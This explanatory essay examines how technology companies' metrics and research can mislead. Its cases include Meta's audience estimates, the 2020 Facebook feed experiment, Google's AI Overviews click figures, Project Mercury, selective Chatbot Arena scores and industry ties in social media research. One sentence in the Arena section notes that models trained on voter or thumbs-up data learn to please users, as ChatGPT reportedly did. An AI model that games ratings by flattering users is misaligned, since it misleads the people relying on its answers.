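Meta gives advertisers an estimate, called potential reach, of how many people an ad could reach. Advertisers who sued in 2018 say that Meta was estimating the number of accounts, according to Midpage, a legal database, and some people have several accounts. An advertiser that wants to show an ad three times to each of 100,000 people will budget for 300,000 showings, but if the 100,000 accounts belong to 80,000 people, 240,000 would be enough.

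The first complaint relied on a 2017 report from the Video Advertising Bureau, a trade group for the television industry. The report found that, for every US state, Facebook's audience estimate exceeded the population, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Class-Action Over Inflated Audience Metrics, Court Confirms*. Television companies compete with Facebook for advertising, but anyone could check the estimates against census figures.

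An honest estimate can also be too high, because some users give false details and Meta can't always tell that two accounts belong to one person. The more serious allegation is that Facebook staff knew of complaints about the estimate from September 2015. Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Trial Brief* (2025) accuses Meta of defrauding its advertisers. According to Search Engine Land's *Supreme Court lets $7 billion Meta ad fraud case proceed*, the advertisers say the estimate was inflated by up to 400%. The US Supreme Court declined in January 2025 to hear Meta's appeal, which was about whether advertisers could sue as a group, not whether Meta had deceived them.

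Both errors made Facebook's ads look better than they were. But two cases are too few to prove much, especially since advertisers have no reason to sue over a number that is too low.

### A feed that changed during the experiment

A correct measurement can mislead readers who misunderstand the comparison. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2020 election experiment in which untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of Facebook's ranked feed than of the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 70% increase described earlier.

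Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the time of the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues didn't report them. Using a different set of Meta's data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the original result.

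Over the 91-day experiment, the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed was 41% lower than that of the chronological feed. About 51 of those days fell on or after election day. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% on those days, then by a rough calculation the usual ranking would still have done better than the chronological feed, but by about 32%.

This estimate mixes two different measures of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues also note that the changes and the experiment didn't cover exactly the same period. If false stories surged after the election, the changes may have had a larger effect than the 24% suggests.

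Meta had an obvious public reason to make emergency changes during a disputed election, and there is no evidence that it made them to influence the study. Guess and colleagues had warned that a different ranking system might have given different results. But a reader who didn't know about the changes could easily assume that the results applied to Facebook's everyday feed. According to internal documents and interviews that Bagchi and colleagues cite, some employees believe that Meta later withdrew the safeguards for the sake of growth.

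Jackson (2024) argued in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* that the public should know more about these changes. Academics often register their plans before an experiment so that they can't alter them to suit the results. Platforms don't have to register changes to their ranking, so a platform that knew researchers were watching could improve its feed for a few months.

Other critics think the 2020 research was too hard on Meta. A companion study found that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation, meaning that the news liberals and conservatives saw overlapped less. The blogger solomonmg argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the study greatly overstated this effect because it measured segregation by website. Science, which published the research, had described the algorithms on its cover as "Wired to Split".

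### Clicks from Google's AI summaries

Publishers complain that AI Overviews take away their readers, because people who get an answer from Google have less reason to visit the site it came from. Reid replied that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly go back. She didn't publish the numbers behind either claim.

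The previous month, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* had given a very different impression. Pew studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a link inside it 1% of the time. Google said the study had "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

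Pew probably misclassified some searches in its study, because it found out which ones produced a summary by repeating them in April. Also, Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and someone who asks when the next full moon is might not have clicked on anything even without a summary.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) later adjusted Pew's results for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still roughly half as high when there was a summary, although the gap was smaller for longer searches. The researchers don't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

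Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen tested the cause directly in early 2026. They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users, according to PPC Land, and removed the summaries for a random group. They report in ProMarket that seeing a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. Clicks on ads didn't change, and people with summaries were no more satisfied with their searches.

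Google's claim and these results can both be true. If summaries appear on 18% of searches, as in Pew's data, and reduce clicks on those searches by 40%, total clicks fall by about 7%. About 8% more searches would make up the loss. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found summaries on only 13.7% of 55,393 trending searches. At that rate, about 6% more searches would be enough.

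A publisher, however, wants to know how many visitors it would have had without the summaries. A comparison with the previous year can't show that, partly because Google introduced the summaries in 2024 and that year probably included some. Reid credits the summaries with the growth in searching. Agarwal and Sen found no effect on how often people searched, though they measured this over only two weeks.

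A stable total can also hide large losses, and Reid acknowledged that traffic had moved away from some sites. Publishers draw attention to the worst cases, which are no more typical of websites than Google's total is. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog that closed after losing 90% of its traffic, but they also cite a survey in which the typical premium publisher lost about 10% of its visits from Google Search.

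### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on a study called Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Meta documents quoted in a lawsuit by US school districts. Meta ended the work and did not publish the results, according to a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2025).

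The school districts allege that Meta buried evidence of harm. Firstpost reports that one employee wrote that a study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another asked whether Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results secret and they leaked. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that the districts also say Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

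Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the research because the method was flawed. He described the study as a pilot to see whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and said it had failed, according to Legal Reader. A drug trial can give some patients a dummy pill, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. If they have read that social media is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. Some staff rejected the idea that media coverage had influenced the answers, according to Fast Company.

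Stone's objection is reasonable, and it also applies to much of the published research on quitting social media. But a study that can't separate expectations from real effects leaves the question open, and Meta could have published the results with that warning. The results would not have been very surprising, since academics had already published similar findings.

It would help to know whether Meta published flattering studies with the same flaw. If it did, the flaw wouldn't explain why it kept this one private. The quoted findings are also about people in general who stopped using Facebook, so they don't show on their own that Meta misled Congress about teenage girls.

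The districts' lawyers chose which internal messages to quote. According to Firstpost, Stone made this point when the reporter who had covered the filing added that his account relied on the "plaintiffs' context". A trial might have revealed more of the record. But Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta and other companies settled the first of about 1,200 similar cases, a month before the trial was due to start. In August, Meta settled a lawsuit for $17 billion and proposed safeguards such as a two-hour daily limit, according to Constellation Research's *Meta Settles Lawsuit to the Tune of $17 Billion* (2026). Neither settlement established why Meta stopped Project Mercury.

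### The best of 27 models

Companies can also choose which test scores to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, people ask two anonymous chatbots the same question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a high rank brings a company publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the ranking site Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several unreleased models in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4, a family of language models.

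Picking the best score makes a model look better than it is. Suppose every version has a true score of 1,300, and luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Versions tested | Average score of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 |
| 3 | 1,308 |
| 10 | 1,315 |
| 27 | 1,320 |

A company that tested 27 versions would gain about 20 points on a rival that tested one equally good model, even though all the scores came from real votes. In practice some versions are better than others, so part of the gain is genuine. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful during development, but they recommend a limit, such as three versions at a time, and want the site to publish every score.

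The bigger companies also received more data from Arena. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. Companies can use this data to train models on what voters like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test made from similar questions. The model may mostly have learnt the voters' tastes, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI rewarded it for users' thumbs-up clicks.

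Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies. They started the study after noticing that their model appeared on the site less often than rivals' models. Some of their recommendations would help Cohere, which is a reason to treat those recommendations with some caution. But picking the best of 27 scores gives a company an advantage regardless of the researchers' interests.

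### OpenAI's economists and advertisers

Tom Cunningham, the economist who led the workshop paper on ranking signals discussed earlier, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". The story came from WIRED. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, the magazine's four sources said that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research suggesting AI could harm the economy, and that at least two researchers had quit over this. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company in a message to staff.

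A year earlier, OpenAI had disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI. It moved the team's economists under its chief economist, according to Fortune (2024). This could have given managers more control over what the economists published, but companies also reorganise teams for ordinary reasons.

The evidence here is weaker than for Project Mercury, because the accounts describe a general reluctance rather than a particular finding that OpenAI suppressed. A company may turn down a paper because it is weak or outside the team's job, and the researcher who wrote it may disagree. But staff who expect a refusal may never start the study, so there would be no suppressed finding to leak.

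Days before OpenAI announced that its ad revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year, advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from the ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Revenue can be high even if ads don't work well, because it measures what advertisers spend, and many of them were trying the ads for the first time.

Companies that sell advertising tend to publicise their most successful customers, while disappointed customers are more likely to complain online, so neither group is typical. Success stories can also overstate an ad's effect. If 2% of people who see an ad for shoes buy them, and 1.8% of similar people buy them without seeing the ad, the ad caused only a tenth of the sales to people who saw it. OpenAI could measure the effect of its ads by withholding them from a random group of users, and could then publish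 the results for every advertiser in the test.

### Who gets to check

Researchers can correct a misleading account only if they have suitable data. Bagchi and colleagues could question the 2020 experiment because Meta had shared data on which links people viewed, but by 2024 Meta hadn't updated that dataset in two years. X and Reddit had also restricted researchers' access. Academics can often get better data by working with a company, but this makes them partly dependent on it.

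Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for ties to technology companies. They counted a tie if an author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff within the journal's disclosure period for competing interests, which is three to five years.

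| Group | Share with a tie |
|---|---|
| Papers with at least one tied author | 49% |
| Papers whose text reveals a tie | 20% |
| Authors | 21% |
| Editors | 34% |
| Peer reviewers who agreed to be named | 30% |

Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. About half of all papers have one, although only a fifth of authors do, partly because most papers have several authors and those who publish most often are more likely to have ties. A tenth of the authors received 79% of the companies' support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

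Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that 66% of the papers had a tied author or editor, and they estimate that the share rises to about 80% when reviewers are included. If each of two anonymous reviewers has a 30% chance of a tie, there is a 51% chance that at least one has a tie. Applying that chance to the other 34% of papers brings the total to about 83%, which is within the researchers' margin of error. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who agreed to be named, which may not be true.

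A tie is also much weaker evidence than a biased result. A psychologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher would count as tied if she later studied Facebook, even if she had never received any money. She could easily leave that out without meaning to hide anything. But the count probably misses many ties too. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

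Ties were especially common in research on why people share misinformation and uncommon in research on how platforms work, which gives some reason for concern. Companies may be steering academics towards users' mistakes and away from the companies' own products, or they may be funding people who were already interested in users' behaviour. The count isn't enough to tell which.

The critics disclosed their own ties to technology companies. Google and Meta had paid for conference accommodation for two of them, and Microsoft has funded a research centre that two of them belong to. They haven't released their data because it would identify individual researchers, so others can't easily check the count.

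Some researchers collect data themselves so that they don't need permission, but the data they get are incomplete. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension worked only on computers, although many people search on their phones. Xu and colleagues ran their searches from servers in Virginia, using software that imitated a person typing on a Mac. A company can fairly call such data unrepresentative while keeping better data private. Google could settle much of the argument about clicks by publishing how often people click on searches with and without a summary, along with the results of any experiments in which it removed the summaries. Bagchi and colleagues think the EU's Digital Services Act could help researchers audit social media platforms independently, if regulators enforce it properly.
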